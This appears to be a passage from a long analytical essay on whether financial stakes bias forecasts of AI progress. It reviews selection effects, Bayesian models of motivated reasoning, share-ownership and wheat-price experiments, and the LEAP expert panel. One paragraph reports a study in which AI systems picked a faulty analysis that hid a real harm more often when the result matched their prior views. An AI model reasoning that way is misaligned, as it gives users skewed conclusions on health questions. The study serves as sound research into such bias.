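Even when nobody is thinking wishfully, financial stakes can change what a person believes by changing what their colleagues are willing to say. Imagine a team of 100 experts in which 40 doubt the company's timeline, but 30 of the doubters keep quiet because they worry about promotion. A new employee hears ten doubters and assumes that the other 90 people are convinced. The employee then moves their own estimate towards the company's, reasoning in good faith from misleading evidence.

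Wishful thinking can also spread. Bénabou and Tirole argue that shared distortions may amplify each other until whole firms are "locked in denial of unpleasant realities". This could happen at an AI company if, for example, optimistic managers borrow heavily to buy chips, so that every employee's wealth depends more on whether progress is fast. In the formula, this raises V for all of them and makes the belief that progress will be fast more appealing. But a company that plans to spend billions on chips also has good reason to want an honest internal forecast.

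Employees may also prefer not to dwell on the dangers of their work. In a 1982 model by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens, which Brunnermeier and Parker summarise, workers play down the hazards of the industry they have chosen and may then fail to invest in safety technology. If AI workers did the same, they should think AI safer than outsiders do. Some of the most prominent insiders, including Amodei, warn about its dangers, so this preference cannot be the only influence on what they say.

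Evidence from the housing market shows how hard it is to identify these processes from opinions alone. Bénabou and Tirole cite surveys of American homeowners during the booms of 1988 and 2003. About 90% expected prices in their city to rise over the next several years. On average, they expected their own homes to gain between 9% and 15% a year for ten years, which would more than double the value at the lower rate and quadruple it at the higher one. The owners had a clear financial stake in rising prices, but they had also watched prices go up, and someone without a house might have made the same forecast after seeing the same rise.

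### How selection mimics bias

AGI researchers have tended to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considered whether the reasons could be overoptimism about their own projects, an information advantage and a selection effect, and found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

A worked example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that researchers' private estimates of when AGI will arrive follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years. The third of them with the earliest estimates join the field, and everyone else does something different. The cut-off is then about the middle of 2043. The mean of the lowest third of a normal distribution is 1.09 standard deviations below the overall mean, so the members' average is

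2050 − 1.09 × 15 ≈ 2034

On average, the people who stayed out expect AGI in about 2058, roughly 24 years later than those who joined, although joining changed nobody's estimate. If the members also receive shares when they join, a survey will show that shareholders expect AGI much sooner than others do, and a critic may conclude that the shares caused the difference.

Real people choose jobs for many reasons, which weakens the effect. If the correlation between a researcher's timeline and their inclination to join is 0.5 instead of perfect, the members' average is about 2042, still eight years earlier than the average for all researchers.

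Selection can also make a group look expert. In the original example, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of about eight years, compared with 15 for everyone, and an observer might take this closer agreement as a sign that the members know something. Grace faced this problem when considering whether the pattern of predictions could reveal its cause. Overoptimism might shorten everyone's waiting time by the same proportion, selection would leave only the early part of the original distribution, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. Grace judged that all three would look similar on a graph and would roughly fit the data.

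The example leaves open whether the members are right. If AGI arrives in 2034, the field will have attracted the people with the best judgement, but if it arrives in 2050, its members' predictions will have been 16 years too early on average. A member could make some allowance for the selection by noticing that colleagues agree partly because people who disagreed went elsewhere. Failing to do this is a mistake, but people could make it without wanting any particular answer.

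### Why honest and motivated reasoning can look the same

The critics Kunda answered pointed out that a person's existing beliefs can explain a conclusion that looks self-serving. If a study finds that AI systems fail at some kind of reasoning, an enthusiast may call it flawed and a sceptic may accept it because of what each already believed about AI.

Suppose that the enthusiast gives a 90% probability to the claim that present methods will lead to AGI, and the sceptic gives it 10%. Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound. They agree that a sound study would find failures 20% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false, and that a flawed study would find them half the time either way. The study reports failures. For the enthusiast, the probability of this result from a sound study was

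0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

compared with 0.5 from a flawed one. By Bayes' theorem, the enthusiast should now think there is a 34% chance that the study is sound. The same calculation gives the sceptic 60%. Each has followed the rules of probability exactly, and each trusts the study more or less according to whether it agrees with what they already thought. Both also become less confident in the claim, with the enthusiast falling from 90% to about 83% and the sceptic from 10% to about 6%.

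Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. Someone who believes a claim because they want to will respond to new evidence much like someone who believes it because of earlier evidence, so researchers can't tell the two apart by watching how they respond. James Druckman and Mary McGrath discussed this problem in 2019 in research on climate change, and Little and Nunnari place that work among several treatments of "observational equivalence".

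The same difficulty arises with inside information. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) sets out a model in which motivated people behave as if they had received an extra piece of evidence in favour of the conclusion they want. In terms of the logarithm of the odds, the model is

belief afterwards = belief before + strength of the evidence + φ × motive

where φ (phi) measures how strongly the motive counts and is zero for an unbiased person. Consider an insider who begins at even odds and then sees an unreleased AI system whose performance would be twice as likely if rapid progress were coming. The insider should move to odds of two to one, or 67%. A shareholder who has seen nothing, but whose motive has the same weight as that evidence, will also say 67%. Anyone who knows only their answers can't tell them apart.

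A person who updates honestly on new evidence may still start from a distorted belief. The enthusiast's starting estimate of 90% may come from good evidence or from years of remembering mainly the successes. If researchers take that estimate as given and find that the enthusiast applies Bayes' theorem correctly, they have tested only the latest update.

### Designs that break the tie

One solution is to give people evidence that should not change their opinion of its source. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants first give a median answer to a question, a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is higher or lower, and judge whether its source is truthful. Since they considered both directions equally likely, an unbiased person has no reason to trust one message more than the other. A tendency to trust the message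 with the preferred answer therefore points to a motive. Little and Nunnari report finding this tendency in a study of this design.

This method would suit AI timelines because it accounts for people's different starting beliefs. An employee whose median date is 2030 and an outsider whose median is 2050 would each be told that the true date is earlier or later than their own. If employees trusted "earlier" more than "later" and outsiders did not, their different starting points could not explain the difference. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* uses the method to find out which questions provoke motivated reasoning. It reports that good news alone is not enough, so researchers should not assume that every pleasant conclusion will produce the effect.

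Another approach varies the order of information. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion from the same facts, whatever order they come in. But someone who already knows which answer they want may read the remaining facts differently. Little and Nunnari tested this with real American ballot propositions. In their first study, learning which party's politicians supported a proposition had the same effect whether people learned it before or after reading the arguments. In their second, they assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference rose to nearly 12% among people who learned their side first.

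Order can affect memory for other reasons, but the contrast between two such similar studies makes them less plausible. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that people who argue for a living may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If that also applies to AI, an executive who pitches to investors every week may be more biased than an engineer who owns the same number of shares but never has to argue for their value.

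Another design varies how much room people have to interpret the evidence. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants judge which of two situations is real from draws of coloured balls, and the researchers vary which situation participants would prefer. Participants also see two possible accounts of how the draws came about. In one version the two accounts are identical, so participants cannot favour one interpretation over the other. If preferences affect beliefs only when the accounts differ, the effect depends on ambiguity in the evidence.

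Researchers can also watch how someone reaches a conclusion. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) had four AI systems analyse invented medical records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang described the exposure as alcohol in some runs and a COVID-19 vaccine in others, without changing the numbers. All four systems had already rated alcohol as the likelier cause. The records also allowed a tempting but faulty analysis, which hid a real harm in one dataset and made a harmless exposure look harmful in another.

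The system GLM-5.2 chose the faulty analysis in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs when it hid a real harm, but in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs when it created a false one. A settled view about the right way to analyse vaccines would not reverse like this, so Yang took this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. Another system, GPT-5.6 Sol, never chose the faulty analysis in either set. A similar study of people could record whether analysts at an AI company keep running tests after a disappointing result but stop after a good one.

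The systems in Yang's study own no shares, and their bias was towards their existing beliefs. People can also search selectively because of what they already believe, or out of loyalty to a colleague or pride in an earlier prediction. A biased search therefore does not show that money caused the bias. To show that, researchers have to change a person's financial stake while keeping their earlier beliefs and information the same.

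## Experiments that change people's stakes or wishes

People who own AI shares usually had a reason to buy them, or to take the job that came with them, and that reason may also explain their optimism. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning shares at random. With enough participants, the groups start out with nearly the same beliefs, knowledge and temperament, so any later difference comes from the shares or from chance.

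However, owning shares both makes people want a company to do well and gives them a reason to learn about it. The experiments differ in how well they separate these effects.

### Shares in oil and solar companies

Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Green*, gave Americans shares in energy companies to see how ownership would affect their views on climate change. In autumn 2024 they recruited 3,806 adults and randomly chose 2,406 of them for six weeks of trading. The other 1,400, the control group, answered the same opinion surveys but did not trade. Half of the traders started with a "green" portfolio of renewable energy companies, mostly solar, and half with a "brown" one of fossil-fuel companies such as Exxon Mobil.

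About four-fifths of the traders had a portfolio worth $50 or $100 and received its final value in money. For the median participant, $100 was about 5% of liquid assets. The other traders had pretend portfolios and knew that the researchers would pay out only one of them, chosen at random. For the first three weeks, people could trade only the type of shares they had started with. After that, they could trade both types.

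The researchers combined nine measures into an index of support for climate action. These included whether people thought humans cause climate change, what they wanted the government to do, and whether they would donate part of a possible $50 prize to an environmental charity. The researchers ran the opinion surveys separately from the trading and gave them a different design, to discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only 13 participants mentioned the environment or climate change when asked what researchers could learn from the trading exercise.

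The table shows how much higher support was in each group than in the control group, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The eight-month figures come from an analysis that used a shorter list of control variables.

| Starting portfolio | After three weeks | After six weeks | After eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable, real money | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.014 |
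| Fossil-fuel, real money | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Pretend | −0.001 | 0.035 | 0.012 |

These effects are small. After six weeks, people with real portfolios agreed more strongly that the government should do more to cut emissions, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. They were also about 8% more likely than the control group to donate to the charity.

The direction of the change matters more than its size. People who received oil shares became more favourable to policies to cut emissions, although those policies threaten oil companies' profits and self-interest should have made them less favourable. Owning shares may have led them to read about the energy business, and what they read may have changed their minds. That could happen with either kind of share.

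Hanlon and colleagues found other signs of learning. People with real portfolios got more of their news from financial outlets and less from social media. They also estimated the companies' emissions more accurately, whichever type of share they started with. The effect on climate views was larger among people who began with below-average support, who probably had more to learn. People who started with fossil-fuel shares rated fossil-fuel companies 0.123 standard deviations worse for the environment than the control group did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were making excuses for companies they owned.

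It is less clear why people with pretend portfolios judged the fossil-fuel companies even more harshly than people with real ones did, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Real money may have softened people's judgement, as motivated reasoning would predict. But among people with real money, those who started with oil shares were harsher than those who started with solar shares, the opposite of what self-interest would produce.

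### What the gap between the groups leaves open

The shared rise makes it unlikely that motivated reasoning was the main influence, but it could have been a smaller one. Suppose that learning raised support by the same amount L in both groups, and that self-interest added M for people with renewable shares and took away M for people with fossil-fuel shares. After six weeks,

L + M = 0.089

L − M = 0.057

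which gives L = 0.073 and M = 0.016. On these assumptions, learning had between four and five times as much influence as self-interest.

The estimate of M is very uncertain. If the two kinds of portfolio had the same effect, a gap at least this large in favour of the renewable group would appear by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The results are compatible with values of M from slightly below zero to about 0.038, or half the size of the learning effect. The experiment would have needed almost four times as many people with real portfolios to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small by the usual standard.

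Even a real gap in support for climate action between people who own different shares could come from honest learning rather than self-interest. Someone with shares in First Solar will probably read about the falling cost of solar panels, and someone with shares in Exxon Mobil about drilling. The gap would then appear if reading about solar power increases support for climate action more than reading about drilling does.

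By the end of the experiment, the groups' portfolios had also become more alike. People who started with renewable shares held nearly 40% of their portfolio in fossil fuels, and those who started with fossil-fuel shares held about 20% in renewables. This mixing could have hidden some of the effect of self-interest. But the gap between the groups was no larger after three weeks, before anyone could mix the two kinds of shares, although self-interest had also had less time to take effect.

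Eight months later the order had reversed, and the people who had started with fossil-fuel shares showed the larger rise. The portfolios had long been paid out by then, so nobody still had a stake from the experiment. The original gap may have been due to chance, or self-interest may have influenced people only while they had money at risk.

The experiment raises the possibility, which critics of AI enthusiasm seldom consider, that owning AI shares makes people more optimistic without distorting their reasoning. A person who receives shares may start following the news about AI, find that the systems can do more than they had realised, and become more optimistic as a result. A critic who proved that ownership increases optimism would therefore still have to show that the optimism was excessive.

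The amount of money seemed to matter little. Support rose by 0.063 standard deviations among people with $50 and 0.080 among people with $100, a difference well within the margin of error. But both sums are tiny compared with an AI employee's holdings, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when shares make up most of a person's wealth.

Hanlon and colleagues report that earlier experiments with politically sensitive shares also changed people's views. Saumitra Jha, one of the team, and Moses Shayo randomly assigned Israelis to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares and found that this increased their support for the peace process. In Britain, people who received financial assets before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union became more likely to vote to remain. Comparing owners with non-owners can't separate learning from self-interest, because participants may have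 learned how much a conflict or a break with Europe would cost the economy, or may have favoured whatever would protect their assets.

### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

In a laboratory, researchers have more control over what people know. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, which always lay between £4,000 and £16,000. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and the others played bakers, who had to buy wheat and earned more if the price was low. Everyone saw the same charts and could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

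On average, the farmers predicted prices £452 higher than the bakers did, a gap of nearly 4% of the possible range. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 experiments. The students had no shares to research, none had better information than the others, and a high or low wheat price did not reflect on their abilities. The most likely cause is therefore the wish for a particular price.

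Students might have misreported their expectations on purpose, but those who did so out of caution would have narrowed the gap. A farmer who expected a price of £10,000 could have predicted £9,000 as insurance, so that the bonus would arrive if the wheat sold badly. Thirteen students admitted to reporting something other than their best guess, and Mayraz left them out of the main analysis. Including them reduced the gap to £390, as one would expect if some had insured themselves this way.

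The more confident students showed more bias, which suggests that students weren't naming the price they wanted because they thought the task was hopeless. If they had been, the least confident students should have shown the most bias.

Mayraz also raised the maximum bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5. Brunnermeier and Parker's model implies that this should have cut the bias to a fifth, but Mayraz found no reduction. The bias was larger for charts that left students less certain, as Kunda's account would predict.

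A weakness of the design is that everyone in a session played the same role, and there were only 12 sessions. A question asked aloud could have influenced a dozen students at once, but the calculation of the margin of error treated each student as independent.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate it in 2022 and found that people leaned towards pessimism instead. In other experiments with money, Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found no sign that people responded more to good news than to bad news about their chance of winning a prize. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, which may explain part of this pattern, because most of the earlier experiments had offered gains.

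The form of the question may matter too. In 2007 Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of many psychology experiments. They found that people were more likely to predict an outcome if they wanted it, but did not find that people gave a wanted outcome a higher probability. A founder who has to name a single year for AGI might therefore show more bias than one who gives a probability for each decade.

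### Betting on what one hopes for

Another wheat experiment suggests that wishes can change what people do without changing what they believe. In *Wishful betting* (Lahav and Santo, 2022), participants profited from either buying or selling wheat, so they too wanted particular prices. They bet more money on the outcomes they wanted, but their beliefs showed no wishful thinking.

If investors behave in the same way, the size of an investment in AI partly reflects the investor's hopes, which can mislead people who treat investments as evidence. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, ran two experiments in which people traded in a laboratory market. Some bet heavily on outcomes they wanted. Others took these bets as a sign that the bettors had favourable information, and changed their beliefs to match. Trading therefore made wishful thinking worse, although one might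 expect a market to correct it.

Something similar could happen when a well-known fund puts several billion dollars into an AI company. Smaller investors and journalists may assume that the fund has seen something impressive. Sometimes it has, because large investors often see a company's unpublished results. But if the fund invested that much partly out of hope, outsiders who assume the amount reflects only what the fund knows will become too optimistic, even if they have no money in AI.

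### Owners who overreact to good and bad news

*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2019) tested whether ownership changes how people learn from news. Participants spent 2,000 experimental points on any three of six goods, which were identical at the start. Each good had its own fixed probability of rising in price each round. Over 15 rounds, participants watched the prices and estimated this probability for all six goods. They earned a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen estimate was close to the truth. Participants had no information to tell the goods apart when they chose, so their choices were effectively random, and the results were similar when the researchers assigned the goods.

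In this game there is a correct way to learn. Someone who begins by treating every probability as equally likely should, after u rises and d falls, estimate the chance of another rise as

(u + 1) / (u + d + 2)

After nine rises and six falls, for example, the answer is 10/17, or about 59%. The order of the rises and falls doesn't matter.

People came close to the correct answers for goods they did not own. When they owned a good, they gave recent price changes too much weight, so they became too optimistic after a rise and too pessimistic after a fall. Wishful thinking would have made owners too optimistic in both cases.

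Attention seems to cause this overreaction. In one version of the experiment, the researchers drew people's attention to goods they did not own by asking only about those. People then overreacted to news about these goods too, although they could not profit from them.

Hartzmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real product, a portable battery. People usually ask more for something they own than others will pay for it. This gap grew when owners and non-owners both saw good Amazon ratings for the battery, and disappeared when both saw bad ones. In a survey of American consumers, shareholders also gave recent market returns about twice as much weight in their forecasts as non-shareholders did. Shares were not assigned at random, so some of that difference may reflect who chooses to invest.

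When most news about AI is encouraging, overreaction to news and wishful thinking would both make shareholders more optimistic than other people, so researchers can't distinguish the two with a survey taken only during a boom. The explanations predict different reactions to a disappointment, such as a new model that barely improves on the last. Shareholders who overreact should become gloomier than people without shares, while wishful shareholders should remain more hopeful than people without shares.

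### A gift of Starbucks shares

*Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership* (Bernard, Cade and Hodge, 2018) looked for bias in favour of a single company, outside the laboratory and over several months. Graduate business students at three American universities each received a $20 investment in either Starbucks or one of three other large companies, and 269 students supplied data. The journal had approved the plan before the researchers collected their data, so they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the results.

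The researchers expected ownership to make people more loyal. Card records and the students' own reports showed no significant difference between the groups in spending at Starbucks. When students voted on who should supply drinks for a school event, 42.6% of the Starbucks shareholders and 41.1% of the others chose Starbucks. The shareholders were also about as likely as the others to support a $15 minimum wage, which could have hurt the company's profits.

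The question most relevant to forecasts of AI was how likely Starbucks was to exceed the market's expectations when it next reported its earnings. The shareholders were no more optimistic than the other students, and their average answer was very slightly lower. Earlier laboratory experiments had found that owning shares can bias such forecasts, but their participants had held the shares for minutes instead of months. Bernard and colleagues suggest that their students may already have had opinions about Starbucks that were too firm for a $20 stake to change much. The same could be true of people who have followed AI for years.

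A few results did suggest that ownership had an effect. The shareholders reported more discomfort at the thought of voting for a measure that would harm Starbucks. Ownership also had a stronger effect on views of the minimum wage among US citizens, and on spending among the students who bought the most coffee and tea. The researchers planned these comparisons in advance, but they made so many that some should look significant by chance. The spending result was no longer significant when the top 5% of buyers were excluded.

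The study found no average effect, but small stakes may still have an influence that it missed. Its results for the earnings question are compatible with a true effect between about −0.27 and +0.21 standard deviations, a range that includes effects like those of the energy shares, which were all below 0.1. The experiment does count against a large effect, such as one that would make most owners of a company's shares noticeably more hopeful about it.

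### Pride and the need to persuade

Outside these experiments, a financial stake often comes with other reasons to be optimistic. In a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster, people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse after placing a bet than just before. Mayraz points out that this could be because they now stood to win money, or because they had made a choice and a losing horse would make them look like poor judges.

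A founder of an AI company is in a similar position. Even a founder who gave away every share would still be known for predicting rapid progress, and would look foolish if it did not come. The wheat experiment ruled out pride as a motive, since the students had not chosen to be farmers or bakers. Researchers have struggled to reproduce its result, so it is unclear whether money has much effect on belief when pride is not involved.

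Having to argue a case can also change what a person believes. In experiments on legal bargaining in the 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and others assigned people to act for either the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Participants had an incentive to predict the judge's award accurately, but those on the plaintiff's side predicted higher awards, and this disagreement made it harder to settle. Mayraz suggests that participants may have concentrated on the arguments for their own side and based their predictions on what they remembered best. The bias would then have come from how they prepared, whether or not they found the belief pleasant.

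Debating competitions provide a similar test, because the organisers assign each debater a side. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that debaters come to believe the side they were given. Engelmann and colleagues add that rewards for accuracy did not reduce this self-persuasion. If executives persuade themselves in the same way, paying them in cash instead of shares would not remove the cause, which is arguing for one side. The same would apply to a salaried critic who argues in public that AI will disappoint.

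### How to test AI shares

Researchers could adapt the energy experiment to study AI. They could recruit several thousand people outside the field and ask them to forecast milestones, each with a fixed definition. They would then randomly assign people different financial stakes and ask for the forecasts again some months later, in a survey that appeared unrelated to the shares.

If an experiment gave one group shares in Nvidia and another group shares in a company that AI might put out of business, the two would have reasons to follow different news. The same problem makes the gap in the energy experiment hard to interpret. Using the design with farmers and bakers would solve it. One group would earn more when the price of a basket of AI shares rose, and the other would earn more when it fell. Both would have the same reason to study the same companies but would hope for opposite results.

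Another group could follow the basket with pretend money, and another could receive shares in an unrelated business such as food. Comparing these groups would show how much of any change came from paying attention to AI and how much came from owning shares of any kind.

| Process | People who gain if AI shares rise | People who gain if AI shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Forecasts move in the direction of the evidence | Forecasts move the same way, by about the same amount |
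| Motivated reasoning | AI timelines become shorter | AI timelines become longer |
| Overreaction to news | Timelines shorten too much after good news and lengthen too much after bad | The same swings, in the same directions |

To measure learning, researchers would average the two groups' changes and compare the result with the change among people who received no stake. Half the difference between the two groups' changes would measure motivated reasoning. The forecasts should include some that researchers can check within a year and some about the 2030s. If Kunda is right about the limits on motivated reasoning, the groups should disagree more about the 2030s.

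The researchers could add the test from *The Fake News Effect*, in which people judge whether to trust a message that the true answer is higher or lower than their own median guess. The test works best for facts the researchers already know, such as the percentage of exam problems a model solved. If people who gain from rising AI shares trusted "higher" messages more often, and people who gain from falling shares trusted "lower" messages more often, their wishes would probably be the cause.

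Such an experiment would need to be large. If the effect of self-interest on AI forecasts were as small as the effect in the energy experiment appears to be, a study of the same size would probably miss it. Larger payments might produce a larger effect, and the bias grows with the stake in both Mayraz's model and Brunnermeier and Parker's. When Mayraz halved the stakes in two sessions, the bias fell by about half, but there were too few students to rule out chance. Researchers could not afford to offer stakes as large as the holdings of Anthropic's employees.

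The volunteers in the experiment would also differ from the people who run AI companies. Engelmann and colleagues found that some people were consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others. If founders tend to be among them, a stake could affect founders much more than it affects the average volunteer.

Share lotteries might provide larger stakes. In India, when investors apply for more shares than a company is offering, a lottery can decide which of them receive any. Economists have used these lotteries to study how ownership affects trading. If an AI company sold shares this way, researchers could survey the winners and losers about AI a year later. Both groups would have wanted the shares, so selection could not explain a difference in their views. But a lottery alone could not separate motivated reasoning from learning, because the winners would have more reason than the losers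 to follow the news, and neither group would be hoping for the price to fall.

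## Forecasts by people with and without a stake in AI

Without an experiment that assigns AI shares at random, researchers can compare the forecasts of people who already have a stake in AI with those of people who don't. More optimistic forecasts from people with a stake would not prove that money caused the difference, since optimists may be more likely to acquire a stake, and inside knowledge could also raise expectations. Agreement between the groups would be more informative. If people who build AI for a living expect about as much progress as everyone else, a financial stake probably has little overall effect on forecasts, unless something else, such as watching training runs fail, makes insiders more cautious by a similar amount.

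### Early comparisons

The earliest comparisons used predictions that people had already made in public. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, took them from a collection assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. For each prediction, AI Impacts estimated the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median year, and its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the number of predictions. The table covers predictions made since 2000.

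| Group | Number of predictions | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers' median predicted date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. They had staked more of their careers on it, so the gap is consistent with motivated reasoning. But the samples are tiny, and the median of 13 predictions is the seventh earliest, so it depends on one person's date. People also made these predictions over at least 12 years, and those who made them later had more evidence to draw on. The gap between the most optimistic members of the two groups was only about five years, while the gap between the least optimistic was at least 60.

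Futurists, who were not building the technology, were as optimistic as AGI researchers, so people outside AGI research also expected AGI early. Some futurists sell books and talks about the future, though, which may give them a stake of their own.

AI Impacts thought selection probably explained part of the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and that the resulting bias was at most about as large as the gap. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers work on AGI, and the average across all AI researchers is correct. An 18-year gap would then mean the AGI researchers were about 16 years too early and the others about two years too late. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 public predictions in the table, much more than a tenth, so an average of published predictions would tend to be too early.

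Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found a similar pattern in a 2018 survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They questioned people at three conferences, two on AI in general and one on human-level AI. Those at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them. Greater knowledge could explain both differences, but so could selection, if people who already held these views were more likely to attend that conference.

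None of these studies sorted people by how much money they had at stake in AI. A student at the human-level AI conference may have had no financial stake, while a researcher at one of the general conferences may have worked for Google.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

People may also want AI to arrive soon for reasons other than money. Some hope that it will cure diseases or extend their lives, and they can benefit only if it comes while they are alive. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that several colleagues who had predicted mind uploading, the copying of a human brain onto a computer, expected it around the time they would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later proposed the Maes–Garreau law, according to which people tend to predict that a technology they want will arrive at the latest date within their lifetime.

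If everyone expected AI just before their own 80th birthday, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in the same collection of predictions, so age and predicted wait were almost unrelated. The Maes-Garreau law probably does not hold for human-level AI, although another influence could be masking a weak effect.

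*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) also did not confirm the law. It found that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. That range would suit a researcher who needs funding, because it is soon enough to justify the work and distant enough that nobody will check the prediction for a long time. It also falls within most people's lifetimes, whatever they hope will happen.

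Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If so, neither expertise nor a career in AI would seem to affect people's forecasts. However, Grace traced this conclusion to a mistake in how they built and read a spreadsheet (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction does not show whether experts know more than other people, want AI more, or both.

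### A panel that answers the same questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids several of these problems because everyone on it answers the same questions at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel monthly since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

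The questions have precise rules for settling the answer. One, for example, asked what percentage of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. The institute also ties some of its rewards to accuracy, using scoring rules that make honesty the best policy. A common rule of this kind charges a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% should expect a penalty of

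0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

If the same person reports 50%, the expected penalty is 0.25. Exaggerating therefore raises the expected penalty, and a single answer combined with others into a median does little to raise a company's share price. These rules don't remove motivated reasoning, because a person who has sincerely talked themselves into 50% will report 50% and expect to do well.

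Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. This made 408 comparisons, six for each forecast. The groups differed significantly in 32 of them, or 7.8%. At the 5% significance threshold used, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences even if the groups held identical views.

If the comparisons had been independent, chance would have produced 32 or more differences only about 1% of the time. But the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, because people gave answers for several years and for optimistic and pessimistic cases. If the industry group happened to include a few enthusiasts for driverless cars, it could differ from the economists on half a dozen forecasts. The 12 extra differences are therefore weak evidence that the groups really disagree. Murphy and colleagues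 considered the total similar to what chance would produce, and wrote that it raises questions about the popular belief that employees of AI companies are more optimistic about progress.

### What the comparison could have missed

Working in the AI industry is only a rough sign of a large financial stake. Of the 76 industry respondents, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 had ties to other leading developers or to heavily funded AI companies. The remaining 35 were found in other ways, such as through recommendations by other panel members, and some of them may have owned little or nothing in AI.

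This mixture would dilute any effect of owning shares. Suppose that a large stake makes a person expect AGI ten years sooner, and that only the 20 people at the five leading companies have such a stake. The industry group's average forecast would then be only 2.6 years earlier. If all 41 people with ties to leading companies have large stakes, the difference would be 5.4 years.

The groups were also too small to reliably reveal modest differences. A comparison of 76 people from industry with 68 economists has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.47 standard deviations, but a much smaller chance of detecting a gap of 0.2. The effects in the energy-share experiment were all below 0.1. LEAP can therefore provide evidence against a large difference between industry staff and other experts, but not against one as small as the effects in the experiment. A comparison of the 20 people at the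 five leading companies with all the other experts would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were about 0.65 standard deviations or larger.

Industry staff were also less willing to take part. Of the 1,640 the institute approached, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 8.5% of computer scientists and economists and 11% of policy specialists. Employees of the top laboratories made up 18% of the institute's original target group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees more weight when calculating the panel's overall forecasts, which made little difference, but did not use the weights when testing for differences between groups. Weighting cannot correct for differences in views between those who answered and those who didn't. If the most committed believers at AI companies were too busy to fill in a monthly survey, the panel would make the industry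 look more moderate than it is.

The other expert groups may have stakes too. A computer science professor may consult for an AI company, and a policy specialist's salary may depend on donors who take AI seriously. The groups could therefore agree because money has little influence on their forecasts, or because it biases all four in the same direction.

Comparing experts with people outside these professions gives a little evidence about whether a stake in AI affects forecasts. Members of the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters were closer to the experts, expecting less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, and the remaining differences were not significant. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters.

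Experts tend to expect faster progress in AI than other people do. But economists and policy specialists expect about the same pace as industry staff, so owning shares in AI companies can't explain most of the difference. More likely explanations are that people who study AI know more about it, or that people who expect AI to matter are more likely to study it.

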